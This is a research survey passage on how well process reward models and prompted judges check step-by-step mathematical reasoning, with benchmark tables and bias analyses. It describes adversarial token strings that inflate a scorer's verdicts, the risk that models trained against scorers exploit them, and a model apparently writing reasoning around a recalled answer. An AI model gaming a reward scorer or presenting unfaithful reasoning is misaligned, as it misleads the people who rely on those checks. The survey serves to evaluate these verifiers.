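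In a more recent comparison, *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues trained two small generative scorers from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and gave the same instructions to four recent commercial models. They trained one scorer on PRM800K and the other on proofs in which every sentence had a formal counterpart that the proof checker Lean could test. The last two columns below give balanced accuracy on whole proofs, which is the average of accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on incorrect ones. IMO-GradingBench consists of olympiad proofs graded by people.

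| Judge | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| 4B scorer trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| 4B scorer trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |

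These ProcessBench scores shouldn't be compared with o1-mini's 87.9 because the instructions differ. Here, each judge had to label every step and then give an overall verdict. Within the table, a 4B scorer trained on PRM800K beats GPT-5.6 Sol on ProcessBench and comes within two points of the Claude models, but it is roughly 18 to 28 points behind all four on the two sets of hard proofs. It accepted about 79 per cent of the IMO-GradingBench proofs, although human graders had found only 30 per cent fully correct.

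A high ProcessBench score no longer implies that a small trained scorer can replace a strong prompted judge. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. They also suspect, but haven't tested directly, that different labelling rules lowered their own scorer's ProcessBench score. Their scorer learned to flag any unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only when it affects whether the solution is valid.

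Scores on ProcessBench may also be close to their ceiling. The three Claude models are within half a point of each other on it but five points apart on Hard2Verify. One possible explanation is that many of the remaining "mistakes" on ProcessBench are disagreements about labels. Experts could settle this by labeling the disputed cases again.

### The kinds of error that scorers miss

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* to test how well judges detect different kinds of mistakes, which ProcessBench doesn't distinguish. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them with a particular fault inserted. This gave 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels in nine categories. The judge labels every step, and its score is a weighted combination of the usual F1 scores for correct and for wrong steps. Random labelling scores about 50.

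| Category | What the judge has to do | Qwen 7B scorer | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Flag a needless step | 49.0 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Non-circular logic | Flag reasoning that loops back on itself | 55.1 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| Empirical soundness | Flag a step that contradicts known facts | 71.8 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Step consistency | Flag a step that contradicts another | 67.3 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
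| Domain consistency | Flag a rule used where it doesn't apply | 66.3 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
| Confidence invariance | Flag a false claim made confidently | 78.5 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | Flag a missing condition | 57.6 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Deception resistance | Flag a subtly altered statement | 69.1 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| Multi-solution consistency | Accept a different, correct solution | 99.7 | 99.8 | 96.2 |

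Overall, people scored 83.8, Gemini 68.8, and Qwen's 72B and 7B scorers 68.2 and 65.5. The 7B scorer does well on plain falsehoods and beats Gemini on confidently stated ones. It is at chance on redundancy, which is understandable because scorers usually learn from labels that count redundant steps as correct. Its weak result on missing conditions is more worrying, since omitting a condition can invalidate a proof.

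High scores in the last row are weak evidence that a scorer can find errors. Every step in that category is correct, so a judge that accepts every step gets full marks. MetaMath-13B, a small prompted model, scored 99.5 in that category and 49.4 overall.

Song and colleagues also found that trained scorers such as Math-Shepherd caught later errors in a solution more often than earlier ones, while the proprietary models did about equally well throughout. A scorer's PRMBench score was almost unrelated to how well it picked the best of eight answers, with a rank correlation of −0.05. The exact figure means little, because the comparison included only seven scorers and their selection results were very close together. The finding still supports the advice in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) to report step-level scores alongside accuracy on final answers.

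### Accuracy on correct and on wrong steps

A single score can hide large differences in how judges treat correct and wrong steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) splits the PRMBench results into the share of correct steps that a judge accepts and the share of wrong steps that it catches.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) | PRMBench score |
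|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 65.5 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 | 50.5 |

Qwen's scorer misses more than two thirds of the wrong steps. ThinkPRM's overall score is only about a point lower, but it catches half of the wrong steps and raises more false alarms. GenPRM catches many more wrong steps than ThinkPRM and raises many more false alarms. If correct and wrong steps counted equally, Qwen's scorer and GenPRM would tie at about 63 per cent, although they are 15 points apart on the official score. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency toward wrong steps partly to training data in which most steps are correct.

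In PRMBench, about 157 of every 1,000 steps are wrong. At the rates in the table, Qwen's scorer would flag 87 of every 1,000 steps, 48 of them correctly. GenPRM would flag about 519, 116 of them correctly. A flag from Qwen's scorer is therefore correct a little over half the time, compared with less than a quarter for GenPRM, but Qwen's scorer misses 109 wrong steps and GenPRM only 41. A person who plans to check every flag by hand might prefer GenPRM. Treating an unflagged trace as sound is a large risk with Qwen's scorer.

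GenPRM's false alarms may partly come from a difference in labelling rules. When Zhao and colleagues labelled its training data, they set the success rate to zero for every step after the first error, whereas PRMBench marks only the faulty steps as wrong. On average, a PRMBench solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the first error comes at step 7.8. About 4.5 correct steps, or 40 per cent of all the correct ones, therefore come after the first error. A judge that perfectly followed GenPRM's training rule would reject all of these, and GenPRM itself rejects 48 per cent of correct steps. Because of this mismatch in rules, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoided the official PRMBench score and counted only whether a judge found the first error. By that measure, their four commercial models scored between 47.1 and 48.6 per cent, hardly more than their best 4B scorers.

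These figures also describe each discriminative scorer at a single threshold. A higher threshold would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

### Disputed labels and missing cases

All of these scores depend on the labels being right, and experts often disagree on hard problems. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that ProcessBench kept, the first three annotators agreed on 47.8 per cent, and 26.6 per cent needed all five annotators. The first three agreed on 95.9 per cent of the sound solutions to grade-school problems. Zheng and colleagues accept that some labels are probably wrong, especially for olympiad problems.

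ProcessBench also excluded about 30 per cent of the solutions because the annotators couldn't agree. This made the remaining labels more reliable but removed many of the cases where a judge is most likely to struggle. A scorer that gets 80 on ProcessBench would probably do worse on a similar unfiltered collection. Unlike the judges, the annotators could also consult a reference solution.

Formal checking doesn't remove these disputes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-examine 30 steps that their method had flagged as unjustified assumptions, without showing it the labels. It judged 13 of them correct and justified. The researchers say that in most such cases, the step was sound but its formal version failed for technical reasons.

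Pandit and colleagues object that the errors in PRMBench, which a language model inserted, may not resemble those that models make naturally. A natural mistake tends to carry through into the later steps, while an inserted one can look out of place or contradict what follows. People checked only a tenth of the cases, and a little over 92 per cent of those had a correct and reasonable modification. If the rest are similar, several hundred cases contain a faulty edit. The original solutions also come from PRM800K, including its training set, so if a scorer was trained on that data, its training may have included the correct version of a solution it judges.

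Nearly all of this evidence is about mathematics. Song and colleagues built an extension of PRMBench for science subjects, and *ProJudge* (2025) tests judges on several disciplines and on problems with images. But the scores builders usually report come from ProcessBench and PRMBench, whose solutions average 7.1 and 13.4 steps. These scores are little evidence of how well a scorer can find a bad inference in a legal argument, or in the hundreds of steps a reasoning model may write before it answers.

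## Do they judge the reasoning or the final answer?

Whether an answer is right usually matches whether the reasoning behind it is sound, so on most test sets a scorer could do well by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without checking the reasoning. Traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning help show which of the two a scorer is judging.

### Right answers with planted flaws

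Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 such cases, which they call Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning, in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench and damaged each solution in one of four ways. The pencil problem from the start of this report can illustrate these. Its correct solution is 4 × 12 = 48 pencils, 48 − 12 = 36 left, and 36 ÷ 2 = 18 each.

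- **Missing premise (258 cases).** The question no longer mentions that the teacher gives away 12 pencils, but the solution still subtracts them.
- **Missing step (228).** The solution leaves out 48 − 12 = 36 and goes straight from 48 to 36 ÷ 2.
- **Shuffled steps (259).** The same three lines appear in random order.
- **Circular argument (256).** Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the solution to assert the answer instead of deriving it, for instance by declaring that 18 is the only number that fits.

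The researchers checked every altered item by hand. They also made two control sets of 861 items each from the same problems, one with the original sound solutions and one with flawed solutions that end in wrong answers. Gemini wrote the flawed solutions, so a judge might have recognised its style. To rule this out, the researchers had Gemini write 240 more flawed solutions that imitated the style of the originals. Five prompted models still rejected between 89 and nearly 100 per cent of these.

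Nine prompted models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, using a rubric and six worked examples. A verdict counted as correct if it gave a flawed solution less than 3 or a sound one exactly 3. With the same instructions, 195 people in the United States each graded nine solutions to GSM8K problems. The process scorers were Qwen's 7B and 72B models and GenPRM-7B. The Qwen scorers rejected a solution if any step scored below 0.5. A fourth specialised judge, Jev, graded each solution as a whole.

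The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Sound solution | Flawed, wrong answer | Flawed, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.3 | 93.8 | 67.8 |
| Three process scorers and Jev, range | 79.3–89.8 | 69.5–93.8 | 41.6–67.8 |
| Nine prompted models, range | 90.5–96.6 | 97.4–99.9 | 25.2–83.4 |
| People | 83.1 | 80.3 | 74.5 |

Every specialised judge did worse than the people at spotting flawed reasoning that reached the right answer. The prompted models varied far more. OpenAI's o1 was right on only 25.2 per cent and GPT 5 on 51.6 per cent, but Claude Fable 5 reached 83.4 per cent. All nine could solve at least 94.7 per cent of the problems themselves, so the difficulty of the mathematics does not explain the weaker models' failures.

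The comparison with people is rough because they saw only grade-school problems. The scoring rule also favours harsh graders on flawed solutions. Someone who picked grades from 0 to 3 at random would be right on 75 per cent of the flawed solutions but only 25 per cent of the sound ones, so the last column of the table is hard to interpret without the first. The people were clearly not grading at random, since they gave full marks to 83.1 per cent of the sound solutions.

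The same applies to Qwen's 7B scorer, the strictest of the four specialised judges. It rejected 67.8 per cent of the flawed solutions with right answers, but also 20.7 per cent of the sound ones. Its results varied widely by type of flaw. It caught 91 per cent of the circular arguments and 49 per cent of the missing steps, and the overall figure implies about 65 per cent for the other two types combined. Missing steps did make rejection more likely, although Sun and colleagues describe 49 per cent as essentially chance level. A scorer that couldn't detect missing steps at all would reject these solutions about as often as sound ones, or roughly 21 per cent of the time.

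When the scorer passed a flawed solution, it usually did so by a wide margin. At each step of a solution, Sun and colleagues recorded the lowest score the scorer had given up to that point. For the flawed solutions it passed, the average of these lowest scores stayed above 0.8 to the end and looked the same as for sound solutions. Raising the threshold would therefore catch few of these flawed solutions without also rejecting many sound ones.

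### Does the answer itself change the verdict?

The drop from 93.8 to 67.8 per cent can't be attributed to the right answers alone, because the two sets also contain different flaws. The solutions with wrong answers contain arithmetic slips, wrong formulas and misreadings, while those with right answers have gaps, reordered lines and empty arguments. Isolating the effect of the answer requires changing it while keeping the flaw the same.

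Sun and colleagues did this with four open models prompted as judges. They took flawed solutions that a model had wrongly accepted and added 1 to the final answer, so that 18 became 19. They ran the model on the changed text and stored its activations, the internal numbers it computes, at the position of the answer. Then they ran it on the original text and replaced the activations at that position with the stored ones, a technique called causal patching. The model processed the same written reasoning as before, but its internal record of the answer came from the wrong number.

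Patching every layer reversed between 52 per cent (Qwen3-4B) and 86 per cent (Qwen3-235B) of the verdicts, while patching a single layer reversed 14 to 47 per cent. Writing the wrong number into the text had a similar effect to patching every layer. The answer therefore directly influences these models' verdicts. The reversal rate did not differ significantly between the four types of flaw.

Changing the answer introduces a new mistake, such as "36 ÷ 2 = 19", which a reliable checker should reject even if it had overlooked the original flaw. This result therefore does not show that the right answer had kept the model from detecting that flaw. In one example consistent with this, GPT-oss-20B first approved a circular solution to an algebra problem, then rejected it after patching because a coefficient was wrong, without mentioning the circularity. The models also did not always check the answer,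 as Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the solutions when the wrong number was in the text.

The judges' written checks are better evidence of bias. In one case, GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution after crediting it with an equation it didn't contain. Sun and colleagues had a language model classify many such checks, and it often found that judges had overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it. The model's labels agreed with a human reader's in about three quarters of a sample of 100, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

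Sun and colleagues did not run the patching experiment on process scorers, but there is reason to expect a different result for discriminative ones, which score each step before processing later steps. A right answer in the last line therefore can't raise an earlier score. Under the minimum rule, it also can't raise the solution's overall score once a step has scored low. A right answer can help only by not adding a low score of its own, or by appearing early, as it may in a shuffled or circular solution. The step scores also suggest that these scorers do more than check the answer. On flawed solutions with wrong answers, the average lowest score fell below 0.5 before the midpoint, usually well before the solution gave its answer.

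A scorer could still favour right answers indirectly if it has learned to recognise correct intermediate values. In the pencil problem, 36 is such a value whether or not the solution derives it. Testing this would require giving a scorer two versions of a solution with the same gap, one followed by a right number and the other by a wrong number.

### Flaws that models make on their own

Planted flaws may differ from natural ones. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on natural flaws, using the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Averaged over the four problem sets, their own 7B and 72B Qwen scorers found the wrong step in 53.9 and 58.1 per cent of cases. Every other open scorer they tested found it in less than half, and the best from another group, Skywork's 7B model, found it in 27.8 per cent. These averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much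 weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. If every solution counts equally, the two Qwen scorers' rates are about 56 and 66 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most scorers tolerate bad reasoning when the answer is right. But a scorer can also miss errors in these solutions because it is bad at finding errors in general. Their published percentages can be used to check this because ProcessBench also has 500 flawed solutions with wrong answers from each of the three harder sets. The table below shows the shares of wrong steps found, calculated by working back from the percentages to the underlying counts. In each cell, the first number is for solutions with wrong answers and the second is for those with right answers.

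| Scorer | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74 / 77 | 70 / 63 | 65 / 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68 / 68 | 58 / 48 | 55 / 56 |
| 7B scorer trained on PRM800K | 48 / 50 | 37 / 32 | 31 / 28 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47 / 27 | 19 / 14 | 14 / 13 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 19 / 13 | 15 / 14 | 14 / 15 |

Whether the final answer is right makes little difference in most cells. The clearest exception is Skywork's scorer, which on MATH found 47 per cent of the errors in solutions with wrong answers but only 27 per cent of those in solutions with right ones. The Qwen scorers did somewhat worse on right-answer solutions in OlympiadBench and about equally well on both kinds in the other two sets. The weaker scorers' low results therefore mostly reflect a general weakness at locating errors. This is an imperfect test of the answer's effect, because the errors in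 the two groups may differ in kind. But errors that leave the answer intact are probably subtler on average, which should make the gaps look larger.

The results also look better when a scorer only has to reject a flawed solution, without finding the faulty step. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built such a test from the ProcessBench solutions with right answers. Qwen's 7B scorer flagged 83.5 per cent of the solutions with flawed reasoning, and the 72B scorer flagged 91.0 per cent. Of all the solutions the 7B scorer flagged, 76.6 per cent were flawed, which implies that it also flagged about 11 per cent of the sound ones. That rate matches its ProcessBench results, so the two tests probably use the same solutions. If they do, the 7B scorer picked the wrong step in more than a quarter of the flawed solutions.

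Ding and colleagues add that the 72B scorer and some other judges tend to be overcritical, flagging trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction, so some of the correct rejections may have been lucky. Even so, the 7B scorer detected natural flaws more often than the flaws Sun and colleagues planted, with about half the false-alarm rate. A likely reason is that many natural flaws are false statements, which, unlike missing steps, are visible in the text.

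### Low scores on the final step

Zhang and colleagues found another sign that some scorers focus on the answer. They scored solutions from a 7B Qwen model and recorded which step got the lowest score. Four scorers (Skywork's 7B model, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and the two versions of EurusPRM) gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in over 40 per cent of solutions. The share was much lower for Qwen's two scorers.

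Under the minimum rule, the final step's score alone then decides the verdict on these solutions. Errors usually begin earlier. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of first errors fell within the first four steps on the two easier sets and between the second and sixth on the two harder ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low final-step scores to the habit of tuning scorers to pick right answers from a set of samples, which they say has made the scorers behave more like outcome scorers.

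The statistic treats a lowest score of 0.97 on the last line of a sound solution, which is harmless, the same as a lowest score of 0.05. The published figures also don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A scorer trained on rollout labels to predict success should give a wrong final answer a low score, since no later step can repair it. The finding shows that some scorers give the final step a special role, but not how often this leads them to pass bad reasoning.

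### Is a skipped step invalid reasoning?

The 49 per cent result on missing steps is a failure only if leaving out a step makes the reasoning invalid. The omission might just be poor exposition. People also scored close to 50 per cent on these cases, so about half the time they thought the reasoning should not lose marks for the omission.

One of the study's examples shows why. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find how far he travelled between the stops. The damaged solution gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the answer without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the missing step but assumed that the student had done the subtraction mentally and gave full marks, as many teachers would.

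The study's instructions are only partly clear on this point. The rubric lists "logical leaps" as a significant error, and in one worked example a shuffled solution receives a grade of 1, but no example shows a missing step. The Qwen scorers received no instructions because discriminative scorers cannot take them. Sun and colleagues therefore held the scorers to a standard they could have learned only from their step labels.

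Other researchers use different criteria for flawed reasoning. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists skipped intermediate steps as a flaw but excludes writing style. The annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) marked a solution as flawed if it omitted essential steps, but could disregard minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Both sets of criteria, like ProcessBench's rule on missing justifications, require a judgment about which steps are essential.

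*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses formal logic to apply a sharper test. A language model translates each step of a proof into logical notation, and a theorem prover checks whether the step follows from the premises it cites. A step can skip any amount of intermediate work and still pass if those premises are enough to prove it. Henry's 25 miles would pass if the step cited the 15 miles in the question, but not if it relied only on the 40 miles remaining. The automatic check agreed with human experts on 95 per cent of whole proofs, compared with 71 to 84 per cent for prompted judges that had also received a reference. Experts can evidently apply a strict standard consistently when every premise is explicit, as in these logic puzzles, but ordinary mathematical writing leaves many premises unstated.

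A gap can also be a sign of something worse than brevity. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions in which a 4B model reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. In some, the model wrote several confused steps and then the correct answer with no derivation. To test whether it could have recalled the answer, they had it respond without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83 per cent of the problems with these jumps, compared with 63 per cent for other kinds of unsound solution. This suggests that the model sometimes recalled the answer and wrote the reasoning around it, although the researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. A judge that assumes the missing steps were sound would credit the model with work it may never have done.

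Telling a judge what to look for seems to help. Mang and colleagues tested three ways of detecting right answers with unsound reasoning. The process scorer ReasonFlux-PRM-7B had an F1 score of 0.38, a 4B model prompted with a list of common faults had 0.55, and a scorer trained to apply a separate rubric to each problem had 0.69. The comparison somewhat favors the last scorer, because its rubrics came from a much stronger model and targeted the faults in the test.

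It is similarly unclear whether shuffled steps count as a flaw. The order of true statements doesn't change what follows from them, but shuffling can make a reader meet a number, such as 36, before learning where it came from. GPT-5.4 called the order of one shuffled solution "not ideal" and gave it full marks, although the rubric's own example should have ruled that out. Sun and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations of three open models. The probe judged 84 to 93 per cent of shuffled solutions correctly, while the models' own verdicts were right on 17 to 50 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that a correct final answer overrides a flaw the model has detected, but it is equally consistent with a model that detects the disorder and treats it as harmless.

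The high score on circular arguments may be partly due to their wording, because the planted ones are full of inflated phrases such as "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". The same 7B scorer was close to chance on the circular cases in Song and colleagues' benchmark, where the solutions are otherwise written normally.

Disagreement over missing steps accounts for only part of the shortfall. Without those 228 cases, the 7B scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions with right answers would rise from 67.8 to about 73 per cent, still 20 points below its accuracy on those with wrong answers. It may be reasonable to overlook a skipped subtraction when testing whether a model can solve a problem, but not when auditing whether the written argument supports its conclusion. In an audit, a high score from this scorer isn't evidence that nothing is missing.

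### Two conjectured causes

Sun and colleagues offer two conjectures about why process scorers fail on these cases. The first is that scoring one step at a time gives too little weight to earlier steps. For example, "36 ÷ 2 = 18" is correct arithmetic, and only a comparison with the earlier lines shows that 36 has no source. This would explain the failures on missing premises, missing steps and shuffled steps, which leave each line correct on its own.

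The second possible explanation is that rollout labels teach the scorer to overlook gaps. A strong model can fill a gap and still reach the right answer, so the procedure may label the step after the gap as correct. The language model that cross-checked the rollout labels for Qwen's scorers may have missed the same gaps. Nobody has yet tested either explanation by training otherwise identical scorers with and without labelled gaps.

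## What else does a high score measure?

A process scorer's score should depend on whether the steps are correct. To find out what else affects it, researchers change one property of a trace, leave the rest alone and compare the scores. With a good scorer, a change of wording would not affect the score, but a change that makes the reasoning wrong would lower it sharply.

### Changes to the wording and to the question

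Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran eight tests of this kind on two open scorers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. GPT-4o altered solutions from ProcessBench and checked that each edit had the intended effect. The researchers also checked by hand the cases where a score changed by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in the trace's score, which can range from 0 to 1.

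| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Steps rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steps padded with extra words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Steps trimmed | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Order changed within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

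None of the four wording changes moved either average by 0.05 or more. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these scorers largely lack the bias toward length and style found in older reward models.

The changed-number test alters numbers in the question but leaves the solution the same. For example, the pencil question might now mention 5 boxes of 10 pencils while the solution still begins with 4 × 12 = 48. The arithmetic is right, so you can find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the question. A drop of 0.85 means that Qwen's scorer nearly always detected the mistake.

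The two columns aren't directly comparable because Tiwari and colleagues took the minimum step score for Qwen, whose scorer looks for the first wrong step, and the last score for Skywork, whose scorer estimates the chance of success. This may explain the large gap on added assumptions. In one example, a solution assumes without justification that two numbers are greater than 20, then continues as before. The assumption should lower the minimum score, but it doesn't change the answer, so it should have little effect on the estimated chance of success.

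Qwen also failed on some traces in this test. Its score changes averaged −0.78 but clustered near −1 and near 0. If every change had been exactly −1 or 0, about 22 per cent of the traces with an added assumption would have kept their scores.

The study doesn't establish which scorer is better at detecting a swapped question, because the paper's text contradicts its summary table. According to the text, Skywork's scorer reliably marks down a solution paired with the wrong question, with changes peaking near −0.8, while Qwen's mostly keeps its high scores. The table, however, shows a larger drop for Qwen. Its figures for Skywork also conflict with the text, because with a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15 per cent of the scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more.

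### Contradictions and missing support

The small effect of removing the question matches an earlier result. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested two Skywork process scorers and two Llama-based scorers, one of which was an outcome scorer. Removing the question changed the Skywork 1.5B scorer's scores less than removing half of the steps did. Deleting all the steps and leaving only the answer changed them most.

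Xu and colleagues then had the scorers choose among several solutions to each problem with part of the input missing or wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| What the scorer received | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama process scorer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 33.0 |
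| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of the steps | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of the steps | 64.5 | 29.7 |
| Solution with an unrelated question | 64.7 | 23.2 |

When the question was removed from their input, the four scorers kept 71 to 93 per cent of the benefit of selection at these pool sizes. Xu and colleagues conclude that scorers mainly judge whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it follows from the problem.

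That conclusion is a little too strong. A written solution usually repeats the facts it needs, as in "four boxes of 12 make 48 pencils", so a person could also rank 16 attempts reasonably well without the question. The poor results with an unrelated question aren't a fault either, because every solution is then wrong for the question shown. A good scorer should give them all low scores, and their ranking would mean little.

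Together, the two studies suggest that scorers are better at finding contradictions than at finding missing support. A changed number in the question contradicts the solution, and the score falls sharply. With no question, nothing contradicts the solution, and the scorer mostly treats the solution's premises as given. An unrelated question may be an intermediate case because it often contains no value that conflicts with a particular step. Difficulty finding missing support would also help explain why Qwen's scorer missed about half of the skipped steps that Sun and colleagues planted.

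Prompted judges have shown a similar weakness. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, took 450 PRM800K solutions in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. They replaced one step in each with an illogical version and asked three models from 2025 to judge whether that step followed from the earlier ones. The models rejected between 83 and 95 per cent of the altered steps, but also 10 to 30 per cent of the originals.

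In a second test, Mittal and Arike deleted steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70 per cent of the middle steps gone, the average rating stayed around 3, which is hard to defend. The exact size of the error depends on GPT-4.1's opinion, because it supplied the reference ratings after seeing the deleted steps.

### Are scorers "fluency detectors"?

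Tiwari and colleagues go further and call current process scorers "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", but their own results contradict a literal reading of this. When they changed the numbers in a question and left the solution's wording identical, Qwen's score for the solution fell by 0.85. A scorer that responded only to fluency would have given it the same score.

The small effect of rephrasing doesn't support the description either, because the rephrased, padded and trimmed versions are all fluent. A direct test would compare a correct solution in broken English with a polished but wrong one, and none of the eight edits provides that comparison.

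A different experiment gives better evidence. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the 1.5B Skywork scorer, a 100-token string raised the average score on eight new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Such strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words like "Therefore" and "Thus". The same search raised the average score by only 0.06 for the 7B Skywork scorer and lowered it by 0.04 for Qwen. The description therefore fits the smallest scorer much better than the other two. The flawed solutions came from ordinary sampling, but models trained against a scorer may find such weaknesses by themselves.

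Good form can also accompany right answers, so it is hard to tell from ordinary accuracy figures what a scorer relies on. In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) trained a small classifier to label each sentence's role in a trace, such as claim, evidence or qualification. They then scored each trace by how well these roles and their order fitted a theory of argument. The method never checks whether a claim is true, yet its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.74 across seven models and 39 benchmarks.

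Much of this correlation may come from easy benchmarks, where models answer correctly and write tidier arguments. On problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got almost identical scores for form (0.581 and 0.582), but their accuracies were 92 and 32 per cent.

### Length

Padding barely mattered in Tiwari and colleagues' tests, but Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *CoLD* that process scorers consistently gave higher scores to longer versions of the same steps. The researchers lengthened steps by repeating them or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in more words. In a manual check of 300 rewrites, 95.3 per cent had kept their meaning.

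They then built pools of 16 solutions per problem, eight originals and eight lengthened versions, and had scorers pick the best. On 500 MATH problems with solutions by Llama-3-70B, Qwen's scorer picked solutions that averaged 595 tokens. After a correction for length, its picks averaged 331 tokens, and their accuracy rose from 45.0 to 49.0 per cent. The corrected score of a step is

$$r^*=(r-c)\,\sigma(b)-\alpha\ell$$

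where $r$ is the original score and $\ell$ is the step's length in tokens. A second, smaller model produces $b$, which rises with length and other signs of wordiness, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the correction. With $c$ at 1.1, a value that worked well, $r-c$ is always negative, so wordier steps lose more.

The two studies can both be right because Tiwari and colleagues measured how far a score moves, whereas the CoLD team measured which solution ranks first. A solution and its longer copy should score almost the same, so a difference of 0.01 can determine which one ranks higher. For example, when the CoLD team raised $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the score of a 100-token step fell by only another 0.009, but the average pick shortened from 351 to 313 tokens. A bias of this size can matter a great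 deal when a user ranks similar traces, though it hardly matters when a user accepts or rejects traces at a threshold of 0.5.

Padding slightly lowered scores in one study and raised them in the other, which near-ties don't explain. This may be because scores in the first study were already near their maximum. Qwen's average could fall by 0.85 only if those solutions had started at 0.85 or higher, which left padding little room to raise them. The CoLD pools contained many wrong solutions, whose step scores had more room to rise. Testing this would require comparing how padding affects high-scoring and low-scoring steps.

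The drop from 595 to 331 tokens overstates the original bias, because a scorer with no preference would still pick lengthened versions about half the time. A longer copy also has the same answer as its original, so choosing the copy can't by itself reduce accuracy. The correction must have changed which underlying solutions the scorer chose. Shorter solutions may be right more often, although a plain length penalty didn't improve accuracy on these problems for the team's own scorer. With other scorers and solution writers, changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.

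### Help for a weaker reader

Roytburg and colleagues measured how easy a correct trace is to follow by giving small language models progressively longer opening portions of it and averaging their accuracy. They call this average "transfer utility". In the pencil problem, a small model that receives only the first step still has to do the subtraction and the division. A trace that leaves out important steps gives the model less help.

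Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between transfer utility and the average step score from Qwen's 7B scorer was +0.016 with all traces included and −0.046 when limited to problems that all 12 models had solved.

With 36 data points, these results can't rule out a modest correlation of up to about 0.3 in either direction. The scorer was also built for mathematics, while two of the three datasets contain graduate science questions and law-school logic puzzles. Still, there is no sign that high-scoring traces are easier for a weaker model to use.

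This matters for anyone who wants a cheap model to monitor a stronger one. On MATH problems, small monitors raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with high transfer utility. For Phi-3-Mini, the rank correlation was 0.87 to 0.90. The link was weaker on the logic puzzles and disappeared on the science questions once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked second to last on transfer utility. No one has tested whether human readers would find the same traces helpful.

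### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is harder to judge because a process scorer receives only the question and the trace. If two models write the same correct solution to the pencil problem, but one used the written steps to calculate 18 and the other guessed it, both get the same score.
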